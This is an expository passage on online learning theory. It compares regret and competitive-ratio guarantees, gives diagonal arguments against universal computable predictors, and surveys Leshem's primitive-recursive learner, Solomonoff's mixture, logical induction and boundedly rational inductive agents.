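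The learner needs almost no regret against the competitive algorithm but must still learn from the others. Giving Hedge unequal starting weights doesn't achieve this, because its regret bound still includes the ηT/8 term for every expert. Daniely and Mansour instead build on Kapralov and Panigrahy's method for two experts. The learner keeps a running tally of how far the competitive algorithm has fallen behind the other expert, giving old rounds less weight. While the tally is zero or below, the learner follows only the competitive algorithm. As the tally rises, the learner shifts towards the other expert, slowly enough that its regret against the competitive algorithm stays below D over the whole game. To cover every interval, the full method adds low-regret algorithms tuned to lengths T, T/2, T/4 and so on.

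This is consistent with the first two versions of the incompatibility theorem, because the learner sees the cost before it moves under both measures here. However, it conflicts with the third version as worded.

Having both a ratio guarantee and a regret guarantee is useful in practice. Suppose a computer's cache holds 100 pages of memory, and each request for a page outside the cache counts as a miss. Daniely and Mansour guarantee a ratio of about 10.4 between the learner's misses and the optimum, which is weak if requests are predictable. But if requests come independently from one distribution, the best fixed cache has at most about twice as many misses as the optimum, and the regret bound brings the learner's average number of misses close to that of the best fixed cache.

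Zhang and colleagues extend the approach to positions in a continuous space and to costs with no known upper limit. Their regret bound also covers moving comparators and grows with the total distance the comparator moves. For some problems, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) studies one such problem, in which options improve with use, and presents a method that learns from data when to switch from a low-regret algorithm to one with the best worst-case ratio.

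### What each bound permits when the costs are harms

Suppose each round causes at most one harm, and a learner has 1,000 policies and 10,000 rounds, so that Hedge's regret bound is 186.

| Planner's harms | Best fixed policy's harms | Harms permitted by a ratio of 2 | Harms permitted by the regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 186 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 286 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,186 |
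| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,186 |

The ratio is stricter when harm is rare or no fixed policy is good. The regret bound is stricter when some harm is unavoidable and the game is long. For example, if both comparators cause 10,000 harms over a million rounds, the ratio permits 20,000 harms and the regret bound permits 11,860.

The zero in the first row depends on three conditions. The ratio must have no additive constant, which rules out the guarantees of Daniely and Mansour. The learner must be able to see danger before it acts, as the coin-tossing game shows. And the costs must consist only of harms. If the planner causes no harm but spends 1,000 on ordinary expenses, a ratio of 2 permits the learner another 1,000 in costs, all of which could be harm.

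*Simultaneous Competitive and Regret Guarantees for TCP Acknowledgment* (Harada, Kawase and Sumita, 2026) gives an algorithm whose ratio guarantee has no additive constant. In the problem it studies, a computer receives data packets and must confirm their arrival. Each confirmation costs 1 and covers all waiting packets, and each packet costs 1 per unit of time it waits. Confirming whenever the accumulated delay reaches 1 follows the same logic as the ski rule and has a ratio of 2, the best possible for a deterministic algorithm. For any ε between 0 and 1, the new algorithm's total cost is at most 2 + ε times the planner's on every run. Its expected regret against the best of k experts is of order √(P ln(k + 1)) + ln(1/ε), where P is the planner's cost.

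The algorithm works with a budget, which is (2 + ε) times the planner's cost so far, minus its own cost so far. If the planner's cost would have been 1,000, the algorithm's cost is 1,900 and ε is 0.1, then the budget is 200. The algorithm learns from the experts in blocks, none of which can use more than half the budget, and follows a cautious procedure to rebuild the budget when it runs low. Some slack is essential, since Harada and colleagues prove that an algorithm held to exactly twice the planner's cost on every run must have regret proportional to P on some inputs.

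A guarantee on total regret still allows terrible individual rounds. Harada and colleagues (2025) study repeated stopping problems and ask whether a learner can have sublinear regret while also doing at least as well in every round, in expectation, as a baseline rule with a known ratio. Suppose a firm sells one item per round to a sequence of bidders. If it sees only the bids up to the one it accepts, even meeting the baseline with high probability forces nearly linear regret, of order T/ln T. If it sees all the bids after each round, it can meet the baseline with high probability in each round and keep its regret near √T, but it still can't meet the baseline with certainty and have sublinear regret.

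## Can one predictor match every predictor a computer can run?

If a learner gives every L-bit program a starting weight of 2^(−L), its regret bound depends only on L and the number of rounds. This bound assumes that the learner can get a forecast from every program in its class in every round. But some programs are slow and others never finish, so the learner's computing power limits which classes it can compete with. No learner that a computer can run has low regret against all the predictors that a computer can run. It can match very large parts of that class, though this takes extra resources, mostly computation.

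This question is usually studied for bit prediction. In each round, the learner sees the earlier bits of an arbitrary sequence, gives a probability that the next bit is 1, and then sees that bit. Its loss is the probability it gave to the wrong bit, which is its chance of a mistake if it guesses at random with those probabilities. A universal predictor for a class is a predictor whose average loss approaches or beats that of every member of the class, on every sequence.

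### The diagonal argument

A predictor is computable if some program produces its forecast for every history in finite time. For any computable predictor Q, we can build a sequence that Q predicts badly.

1. Run Q on the history so far, which is empty at the start.
2. If Q gives the next bit a probability of at least ½ of being 1, make that bit 0. Otherwise make it 1.
3. Add the bit to the history and return to step 1.

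In every round, Q gives the wrong bit a probability of at least ½, so its loss after T rounds is at least T/2. These three steps are a program that generates the sequence, and a predictor P can name each next bit with certainty by following them. P is computable and never makes a mistake, so Q's regret against P is at least T/2.

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) proves a version with T/3 instead of T/2. The difference arises because a computer can only approximate a probability such as 1/√2, so it can't always tell which side of ½ a forecast is on. Leshem relates the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's case against universal methods of induction.

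P needs hardly more computing power than Q, because it runs Q once on the history and predicts the bit to which Q gives the lower probability. We call P the contrary predictor of Q. The argument therefore also applies to smaller classes. If a class contains a contrary predictor for each of its members, no member can have sublinear regret against the whole class. A learner with sublinear regret against such a class must compute something that no member of the class can.

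### Finite-state predictors

A finite-state predictor has S internal states. Each new bit moves it from one state to another according to a fixed rule, and its forecast depends only on its current state. There are S^(2S) rules for moving between the states and 2^S ways to assign a guess to each state. With 10 states, there are about 10^23 predictors. Hedge's regret bound against all of them over 10,000 rounds is only 515, or 0.05 per round, but the learner would have to run 10^23 predictors in parallel.

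Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, found an efficient method that works for every S at once. It relies on the fact that remembering recent bits is nearly as good as having states. A Markov predictor of order k bases its forecast on the last k bits alone. On any sequence, the error rate of the best such predictor exceeds that of the best S-state predictor by at most

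√(ln S / (2(k + 1))).

This is because a machine with S states can store at most log₂ S bits of information about the past. The proof divides this information among the k + 1 context lengths from 0 to k, so for at least one length, knowing the machine's state as well as the recent bits adds at most (log₂ S)/(k + 1) bits of information about the next bit.

The learner therefore only has to compete with Markov predictors while slowly raising the order. It can do this with the Lempel–Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts a sequence into phrases, each the shortest string that hasn't already been a phrase. For example, it cuts 00101010100 into 0, 01, 010, 1 and 0100. To predict the next bit, the learner takes the current phrase so far and counts how often each bit came next in earlier phrases that began the same way. It guesses the more frequent bit, and randomises when the counts are close. Phrases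 get longer as the sequence goes on, so the learner uses increasingly long contexts.

This learner's average loss approaches that of every finite-state predictor on every sequence, but the proven bound on the gap shrinks only like 1/√(log T). Halving the bound requires raising the number of rounds to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. The learner is not a finite-state predictor, because its table of phrases keeps growing. Some such growth is unavoidable, since a finite-state learner's contrary predictor would also be finite-state, and so would be one of the predictors the learner has to match.

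### Memory that grows with the data

Feder and colleagues fix the number of states and let the number of rounds go to infinity. Ziv and Merhav (2007), in *On Context–Tree Prediction of Individual Sequences*, instead let the comparators have more states in longer games. Their comparators use context trees, in which the number of recent bits a predictor uses depends on what those bits are. One tree might use only the last bit if it is a 1, but the last two if it is a 0. A comparator can also use some of its states for an opening phase, in which it tracks the entire history.

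Ziv and Merhav prove that one learner can match all comparators with S states, at a rate that holds for every sequence, if and only if S grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. When it does, their algorithm's excess error rate is of order (S/T)^(1/3). They also give a version that doesn't require T in advance. Against Markov predictors of any fixed order, its bound can shrink like T^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds.

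Matching fails when S is proportional to T. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and comparators can have 1,001 states. A comparator can use 1,000 states to store the first 1,000 bits of a sequence, one bit per state, and its last state to guess 0 from then on. If the first 1,000 bits are coin tosses and the rest are 0, some comparator makes no mistakes, while any learner, however powerful, makes 500 mistakes on average in the first 1,000 rounds. If the number of states stays at a tenth of the number of rounds, the learner's expected regret per round is at least about 0.05 however long the game lasts.

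This is a milder form of the problem with the class of all possible forecast sequences, whose regret bound grows linearly with T. Extra computing power doesn't help, because the comparators can have the answers built in.

### Programs with a time limit

Finite-state predictors can miss patterns that are obvious to a short program. Merhav (2024), in *On Jacob Ziv's Individual-Sequence Approach to Information Theory*, gives the example of the counting sequence, which lists all strings of one bit, then all strings of two bits, and so on:

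0 1 00 01 10 11 000 001 010 …

A few lines of code can generate the counting sequence, but no finite-state encoder can compress it without losing information. Feder and colleagues prove that finite-state predictors do no better than coin tossing on exactly those sequences that finite-state encoders can't compress. So no finite-state predictor does better than coin tossing on the counting sequence in the long run.

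A natural next class is all programs that run within a time limit. According to Leshem, Vladimir Vovk built forecasters in 1992 that compete with simple forecasting systems under explicit time limits, with the number of rounds and the time budget fixed in advance.

The brute-force approach achieves low regret but requires a lot of computation. For example, the class could contain all programs of up to 30 bits, with each one stopped after a million steps per round and any missing forecast replaced with ½. There are about two billion such programs, and Hedge's regret bound against them over 10,000 rounds is 328, or 0.03 per round. But the learner needs about 2 × 10^15 steps per round, two billion times each program's limit. The diagonal argument shows only that the learner's program must be slightly longer or slower than the class allows, not that it needs this much computation.

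### Programs that always finish

Leshem removes the common time limit and competes with all primitive-recursive forecasters. A primitive-recursive program can use loops but must fix the number of repetitions before each loop starts. Such a program always finishes, and anyone can check that it follows this rule by reading its text. The class includes all finite-state predictors, as well as predictors that search the whole history and use ever more memory. Leshem notes that it also includes trained language models with fixed weights and finite precision, as long as the computation behind each forecast has a primitive-recursive limit.

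A computer can list all these forecasters and run any of them. Leshem's learner works as follows.

1. List every primitive-recursive forecaster whose probabilities are fractions, as expert 0, expert 1, expert 2 and so on.
2. Admit expert e in round e(e + 1)/2, counting rounds from 0. New experts therefore join in rounds 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, and about √(2T) of them are active after T rounds.
3. Give expert e a starting weight of 1/((e + 1)(e + 2)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they sum to 1.
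4. For the rounds before an expert joined, charge it the learner's own losses.
5. In each round, weight the active experts by starting weight and total past loss, as Hedge does, and forecast the weighted average of their probabilities. The learning rate η starts at 1 and falls by a factor of √2 each time the number of rounds doubles.

Each round uses finitely many programs and all of them finish, so the learner is computable. The proof of its regret bound follows the proof for Hedge, with an extra charge for late admission. Since the learner and the expert have equal losses on paper until the expert joins, the only additional regret comes from what the expert would really have lost in those rounds. That is at most one unit per round. After T rounds, the regret against an admitted expert e is at most

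e(e + 1)/2 + √T × (ln((e + 1)(e + 2)) + 0.43).

| Expert | Round in which it joins | Bound on average regret after a million rounds | After a billion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 0.51 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 50,005,000 | not yet admitted | 0.05 |

The bound on average regret goes to zero for every expert, but this can take extremely long. If the list is ordered by program length, a 40-bit program (five characters of text) could be about a trillion places down. It would then join after some 6 × 10^23 rounds, which would take 19 million years at a billion rounds per second. Admitting experts faster would shorten the wait but require running more programs in every round. Even a single program can take astronomically long to produce a forecast, and Leshem presents the theorem as a result about what is computable, without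 claiming efficiency. The guarantee also applies only to each fixed forecaster, not to the best forecaster chosen afresh for each T. Ziv and Merhav's example shows that the latter can be impossible to match.

Leshem then proves that no primitive-recursive predictor can do what this learner does. The contrary predictor of a primitive-recursive predictor is also primitive-recursive, so the diagonal argument applies. The step that takes the learner outside the class is the procedure that runs expert e on a history, given any number e and any history. Each expert is primitive-recursive, but this procedure is not, because no program restricted to loops of preset length can run every program restricted in that way.

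For many random sources, a still larger comparator class would not lower the learner's long-run average loss. Leshem considers computable sources that are stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that their statistics stay the same over time and show up in any one long run. On every sequence from such a source that passes all effective tests of randomness, the learner's average loss converges to the lowest value that any computable predictor can achieve. Leshem proves this by showing that Prediction by Partial Matching, a method from data compression, is primitive-recursive. That method already reaches the optimum for these sources, so a learner that competes with it does too. Leshem extends the result to some sources whose statistics change, including hidden Markov models whose parameters vary over time in a primitive-recursive way.

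### Sequences that defeat a whole class

Larger classes make a difference on sequences that follow a rule but look random to weak predictors. The Grzegorczyk hierarchy divides the primitive-recursive functions into levels, roughly by how fast they can grow. Building on a 1969 result by Di Paola, Leshem shows that for every level from the third up, there is a sequence on which the average loss of every forecaster at that level tends to ½. A program one level higher generates the sequence and is on Leshem's list, so the learner's average loss on the sequence goes to zero. On the sequence for the third level, the average loss of every finite-state predictor also tends to ½.

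Leshem also constructs a single computable sequence that defeats every primitive-recursive predictor. It consists of blocks, and block k has k³ bits. To choose block k, Leshem takes the first k predictors on a list of all primitive-recursive predictors that make definite guesses, then tries the possible blocks in order until each of the k predictors makes k³/2 mistakes, give or take k².

Such a block always exists. When a block's bits are coin tosses, each predictor's number of mistakes has the same distribution as the number of heads in k³ tosses. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of blocks that fail the test for at least one predictor is at most 2k × e^(−2k). When k is 10, the block has 1,000 bits, each of the ten predictors must make between 400 and 600 mistakes, and fewer than one block in 20 million fails.

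Every predictor on the list is included in the test from some block onwards, and k² becomes negligible compared with k³, so each predictor's error rate tends to ½. Forecasters that give probabilities do no better, because a combination of yes/no predictors can approximate each of them arbitrarily closely. But every search for a block ends, so the sequence is computable, and a computable predictor predicts all of it correctly.

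Leshem's learner can also drive its average loss to zero on this sequence if its experts are listed in a suitable order. Every second expert on the list is a lookup table, with table k storing the first k blocks of the sequence and guessing 0 after that. A finite table is primitive-recursive, so the tables already belong to the class. Table 10 joins in round 190, well before block 10 begins in round 2,025. Each table eventually fails, but by then the learner has switched to a later one. After 100 blocks, or 25.5 million rounds, the bound on the learner's average loss is 0.003.

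So an aggregate of experts can do far better in the long run than any one of them. In this example, though, that result depends heavily on the order of the list. A designer who knows how to generate the sequence has put the tables where the learner will reach them in time. With a different order, the regret theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the average loss will be at most about ½, because no fixed expert on the list does better than that in the long run.

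### A ladder without a top

Leshem's construction works for any class of predictors that always finish, as long as a computer can list the class and run its members. One example is the class of all programs that can be proved to always finish using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For any such class, a designer can add the new learner and its contrary predictor to the list, build another learner that competes with the larger class, and repeat this forever.

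No computer can list every computable predictor and nothing else, because it would have to pick out exactly the programs that finish on every history, and no program can do that. Avoiding lists wouldn't help, because the diagonal argument applies to every computable learner. Any guarantee that a computable learner achieves must therefore leave out some computable predictors, including the learner's own contrary predictor.

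### Solomonoff's mixture

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that competes with every computable predictor. Its guarantee is much tighter than √T, but it is for a different loss, called log loss. Under log loss, a forecaster loses log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The loss is 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5, 0.15 bits for a forecast of 0.9 for the right bit, and infinite for ruling out the right bit. Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, explain that log loss is directly connected to data compression. A forecaster's total log loss is almost exactly the number of bits to which its forecasts can compress the sequence.

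Take all forecasting programs in a language where no program is the beginning of another, including programs that may get stuck. For a sequence x, let P(x) be the product of the probabilities that a program gave to the bits of x as they came, or 0 if it got stuck on the way. Solomonoff's mixture gives x the total

M(x) = sum over all programs of 2^(−L) × P(x),

where L is the length of the program in bits. Its probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x).

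The bound takes two lines to prove. No term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for any one program:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−L) × P(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x)) + L.

The mixture's successive forecasts multiply to at least M(x), so its total log loss is at most the left side. The right side is the program's total log loss plus its length. The mixture therefore loses at most L bits more than an L-bit program, however long the sequence is. The proof of Hedge's bound also kept only one expert's weight from a sum, but that bound includes an extra ηT/8 for the learner's imperfect updates. Under log loss, that term and the dependence on T disappear.

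For a million-bit program, the total extra loss is at most a million bits, whether the game lasts a million rounds or a trillion. The bound also limits mistakes when a program predicts the sequence perfectly. If that program is L bits long, its log loss is zero, so the mixture's is at most L bits. Every round in which the mixture gives the right bit a probability of ½ or less adds at least 1 bit to its loss, so there can be at most L such rounds. If a 1,000-bit program predicts a sequence without error, the mixture gives the wrong bit the higher probability at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

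No computer can calculate these forecasts. A computer can run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding each program's contribution to M(x) when it arrives, which gives a lower bound on M(x) that keeps improving. But no general method can distinguish a program that is stuck from one that is slow, so the amount still missing is unknown. A forecast is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can later rise or fall by an unknown amount.

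The diagonal argument shows that no other way of calculating the forecasts would work. Suppose a computer could calculate the mixture's forecasts to any desired precision. It could then generate a sequence in which the mixture gives every bit a probability of at most 2/3, so the mixture would lose at least 0.58 bits per round. Since this sequence would be computable, some program of L bits would predict it perfectly, and the mixture's total loss could never exceed L. But its loss would be at least 1.16L after 2L rounds, which is a contradiction.

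A computable approximation, such as a mixture that stops every program after a set time, is still a computable predictor, so it too has a contrary predictor. Efficient methods for small classes also exist under log loss. Sagan and Weissman (2024), in *A Family of LZ78-based Universal Sequential Probability Assignments*, prove that a family of forecasters based on Lempel–Ziv phrases matches every finite-state forecaster. Some of these forecasters run in time proportional to the length of the sequence.

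Statistical testing has a similar divide. *Predictions as statements and decisions* (Vovk, 2006) describes Leonid Levin's 1976 result that a forecasting strategy can make ideal forecasts, meaning forecasts that pass a universal statistical test. Levin's strategy isn't computable. But Vovk reports that in a wide range of forecasting games, for any single computable law of probability, a computable strategy can make forecasts that are ideal by that law.

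Even Solomonoff's mixture predicts most sequences hardly better than a forecaster that always says ½, whose log loss on a sequence of length n is n bits. The probabilities M(x) that the mixture assigns to the 2^n sequences of that length sum to at most 1, so its loss can be m or more bits lower than n on at most one sequence in 2^m. For example, its loss is 20 or more bits lower on fewer than one sequence in a million, even if the sequences are a billion bits long. Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, in *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?*, extend this result beyond log loss and find that on most sequences, an ideal universal predictor with unlimited running time loses almost as much as a trivial one.

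## What do theories of bounded rationality compare an agent with?

The standard theory of rational choice compares an agent's choices with the best available action, given everything the agent knows. It assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its knowledge. By that standard, anyone who knows the rules of chess should play it perfectly, and anyone offered a bet on the 10^100th binary digit of π should compute the digit.

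Real agents can't meet this standard or use it to decide what to do instead. Theories of bounded rationality therefore use comparators that respect limits on computing power or knowledge. They also have to address the diagonal argument, because a program that does the opposite of whatever the agent does is hardly more difficult to run than the agent. Four theories do this in quite different ways.

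### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares an agent's program with every other program that could run on the same machine. The designer starts with a set of possible environments and a probability for each. A program's value is its expected utility when the machine runs it in those environments. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program for that machine has a higher value.

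The definition ranks programs rather than actions because computing takes time. A chess program that searches until it finds the perfect move may take 10^50 times too long, so it loses on time and has low value. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs, a small fraction of which play legal chess. At least one of these has the best expected score against a given group of grandmasters under tournament rules, and any such program is bounded-optimal. Russell and Subramanian do not identify one.

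They do find the best program for simpler tasks, such as sorting mail. A sorting machine reads the address on each letter and must route it before the next arrives. Suppose the machine has three reading procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter arrives at a random moment within 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best result it has.

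| Program | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 2-second procedure only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| All three, fastest first | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

No other sequence does better than 0.25. If the machine always had at least 7 seconds, the best program would run only the 7-second procedure and earn 0.7.

A bounded-optimal program never has positive expected regret against its comparator class, even though it belongs to that class. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because it requires an environment built to defeat one particular program. Here, the program's designer knows the probabilities of the environments before choosing the program.

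However, the designer has to find the program, which may take far more computing power than the machine has. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that this moves the decision problem from the agent to its designer, who may face the same paradoxes. Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality, which generalizes a notion of optimality from complexity theory. They construct programs that have this property whatever the deadlines are.

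Choosing among programs instead of actions can change what counts as rational. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. If unbounded players repeat the game a fixed number of times, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Russell and Subramanian cite Neyman's theorem that players that are finite-state machines have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, if their number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

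### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Bounded optimality judges an agent only by the results of its behaviour. Logical induction is a standard for an agent's beliefs, particularly about mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check.

Probability theory rules out uncertainty of this kind, because it requires every claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is. A reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

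A classic argument for those laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) notes that a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can set up such bets. Only a reasoner who knows all of logic is safe from every bookmaker. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) therefore requires only that bookmakers with limited computing power can't cause the reasoner unlimited losses.

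Their reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 each day for every sentence in a formal language. The price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true. Anyone can buy or sell shares at that price, and a share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, for instance all those with proofs of at most n characters by day n.

The comparator class consists of polynomial-time traders. Each is a program whose computing time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. A trader's orders can depend on the day's prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

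A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. These gains and losses are calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far allow. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at $0.50 forever, a trader could exploit the market by buying one share a day. If the proof appeared on day 100, the trader would have risked about $50 by then and would gain $0.50 a day from then on. A market that no trader in the class can exploit is a logical inductor.

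Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows.

1. List all the polynomial-time traders, and let only the first n of them trade on day n.
2. Make a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, and scale down that copy's orders so that it can never lose more than $b.
3. Combine all the copies into one firm, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). The firm can then never lose more than $2.
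4. On day n, search for prices at which the firm's orders can earn at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The search in step 4 always succeeds. Suppose we raise the price of each sentence the firm would buy and lower the price of each one it would sell, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Since the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The search finds a close approximation to them.

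Over all days, the firm earns less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar. If any trader could exploit the market, a copy of it with a large enough budget would win without limit. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those winnings, so it would also win without limit, which contradicts the 1 dollar bound.

One sign of this criterion's strength is that prices can become accurate before proofs are available. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program, but the run may not finish until long after day n. The price of the nth sentence on day n nevertheless tends to $1. If it kept dropping below $0.99, a trader could buy a share at each drop, wait for the proof, collect at least a cent and start again. The trader could win an unlimited amount without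 ever risking more than a dollar.

The other consequence concerns sentences about the prices themselves. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below $0.80. It is therefore true and underpriced at any price below $0.80, and false and overpriced at any other price. Traders' orders change continuously with the price, so some price balances them, but none would if traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at $0.80. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the inductor's prices for these sentences converge to $0.80. As in the diagonal argument, then, there is a sequence of facts that contradicts the prices, but no efficient trader can make unlimited money from it.

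In the limit, a logical inductor is also nearly as good as Solomonoff's mixture. Each sentence's price converges, since otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the limiting prices give every finite bit sequence at least a fixed fraction of the weight the mixture gives it. The limiting prices' total log loss therefore exceeds the mixture's by at most a constant.

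None of this gives a useful guarantee after any particular number of days. The firm can't lose more than $2 or win more than $1, so the copy of trader k with budget b can win up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the 20th trader on the list and a budget of $5, that limit is about $100 million. Solomonoff's mixture halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. This construction instead halves it for each extra place on the list, and even a short program can be very far down the list.

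We also can't compute how long to wait before trusting the prices. Suppose a computable formula gave, for every sentence with a proof, a day after which its price stays above any chosen level below $1. Then a computer could determine whether any given sentence has a proof by searching for one while watching the price. If the price was still too low after the stated day, the sentence would have no proof. One of the two searches would always end, because the price of a sentence without a proof converges to less than $1. But no program can decide which sentences have proofs in a theory such as Peano arithmetic, so Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no such formula is computable for any logical inductor.

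### Testing hypotheses against their promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't choose actions. Oesterheld and colleagues note that using the inductor's probabilities to maximize expected utility is problematic, because it requires claims about what would happen if the agent took an action that it doesn't take. Their theory avoids such claims by defining no reward for the options the agent doesn't pick. In each round, the agent picks one of finitely many options and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

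In each round, the agent also estimates the reward it will get. The comparator class consists of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward in every round. The class might contain, for example, all hypotheses that a computer can run within some time limit. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two conditions.

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
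- It covers every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The hypothesis's record, which is the total reward in those tests minus the total it promised, must fall without limit.

Together, these conditions ensure that the agent gets the reward that a reliable hypothesis promises. If a hypothesis's promises always hold, its record can never fall, so the agent can't keep estimating less than the hypothesis promises. And since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must keep up with its estimates.

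Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on digits of π. In round t, the agent chooses between a known sum and a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π in position 2^t is 1, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the known sum alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, and the agent has too little computing power to predict the digits better than chance.

1. One hypothesis always recommends the known sum and promises exactly that sum. It never breaks its promise, so from some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least the known sum.
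2. Another always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. Its tests pay 0.5 on average, so its record rises, and the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on.
3. In the long run, the estimate is therefore at least 0.5 when the known sum is 0.3, and at least 0.8 when it is 0.8.
4. The agent must then earn at least 0.65 on average. The only way to do so is to bet when the sum is 0.3 and take the sum when it is 0.8, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

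A perfect Bayesian would have had to compute every digit, whereas the BRIA learns to treat the digits as coin tosses.

Oesterheld and colleagues build a BRIA by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no wealth and receives a small allowance each round. It bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner then pays its bid and receives the reward.

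No hypothesis can go into debt, so the bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total of all allowances. In one suitable schedule, hypothesis i gets an allowance of 1/(t × i²) in round t, starting in round i + 1. After 10,000 rounds, the allowances total at most about 16, so the agent overestimates its rewards by no more than 0.0016 per round on average.

The allowances also ensure coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, its wealth must be too low to bid its full promise, and therefore below 1. But its allowances add up to infinity over time, so it must have lost nearly all of them in rounds it won where the reward fell short of its promise.

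This can take a very long time. If a rival keeps bidding 0.5, hypothesis 10 can't outbid it until its allowances total more than 0.5, which takes more than 10^22 rounds under this schedule. An allowance of 1/(√t × i²) shortens the wait to about 800 rounds but raises the bound on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033. The designer faces a trade-off similar to the one in choosing Hedge's learning rate. The theorem covers only the limit of infinitely many rounds.

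A BRIA can't belong to the class it covers if the class contains every hypothesis within some limit on computing time. If it did, the class would also contain a contrary hypothesis that computes the agent's choice, recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. This hypothesis would outpromise the agent again and again, and the agent would never test it, because it never chooses what the hypothesis recommends. Even if the hypothesis gave bad advice, the agent would fail because it had no evidence against it. The auction needs more computing time than the class allows, by a factor that must grow without limit but can grow as slowly as the designer likes.

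### The case against regret

Oesterheld and colleagues use a problem they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer to explain why they didn't require sublinear regret instead. The agent chooses between a sure payoff of ½ and an offer that pays 1 if a predictor expects the agent to refuse it and 0 otherwise. The predictor knows the agent's program, so it is always right about a deterministic agent.

The offer was worth 1 in every round the agent refused it, so under standard regret, always taking the offer scores 1 in each of those rounds.

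| Share of rounds in which the agent takes the offer | Agent's average reward | Average for "always the sure ½" | Average for "always the offer" | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| ½ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A deterministic agent's average regret can't go below 0.25, so its regret can't be sublinear. Minimizing regret also lowers the agent's reward. The agent with the least regret earns 0.25 a round, half of what it would get by always refusing the offer. A BRIA learns to refuse, because a hypothesis that recommends refusing and predicts a reward of 0.5 is always accurate.

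If the agent randomizes and the predictor can't foresee the random draws, standard bandit algorithms such as Exp4 have sublinear regret again. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, and agree that artificial agents can nearly always randomize in practice, since predicting their choices would require knowing the exact state of the machine and all its inputs, including any hardware random number generator. But they think a theory of rational choice should assume as little as possible about the decision problem, and shouldn't depend on unpredictable random numbers always being available.

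Randomizing also doesn't ensure that low regret goes with high reward. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program with fresh random draws, and the agent takes the offer with probability p. The offer then gives an average reward of 1 − p. Regret is sublinear only if p settles at ½, where the agent gets 0.50 a round, the same as if it always refused. With p = ¼, it would get 0.5625 a round.

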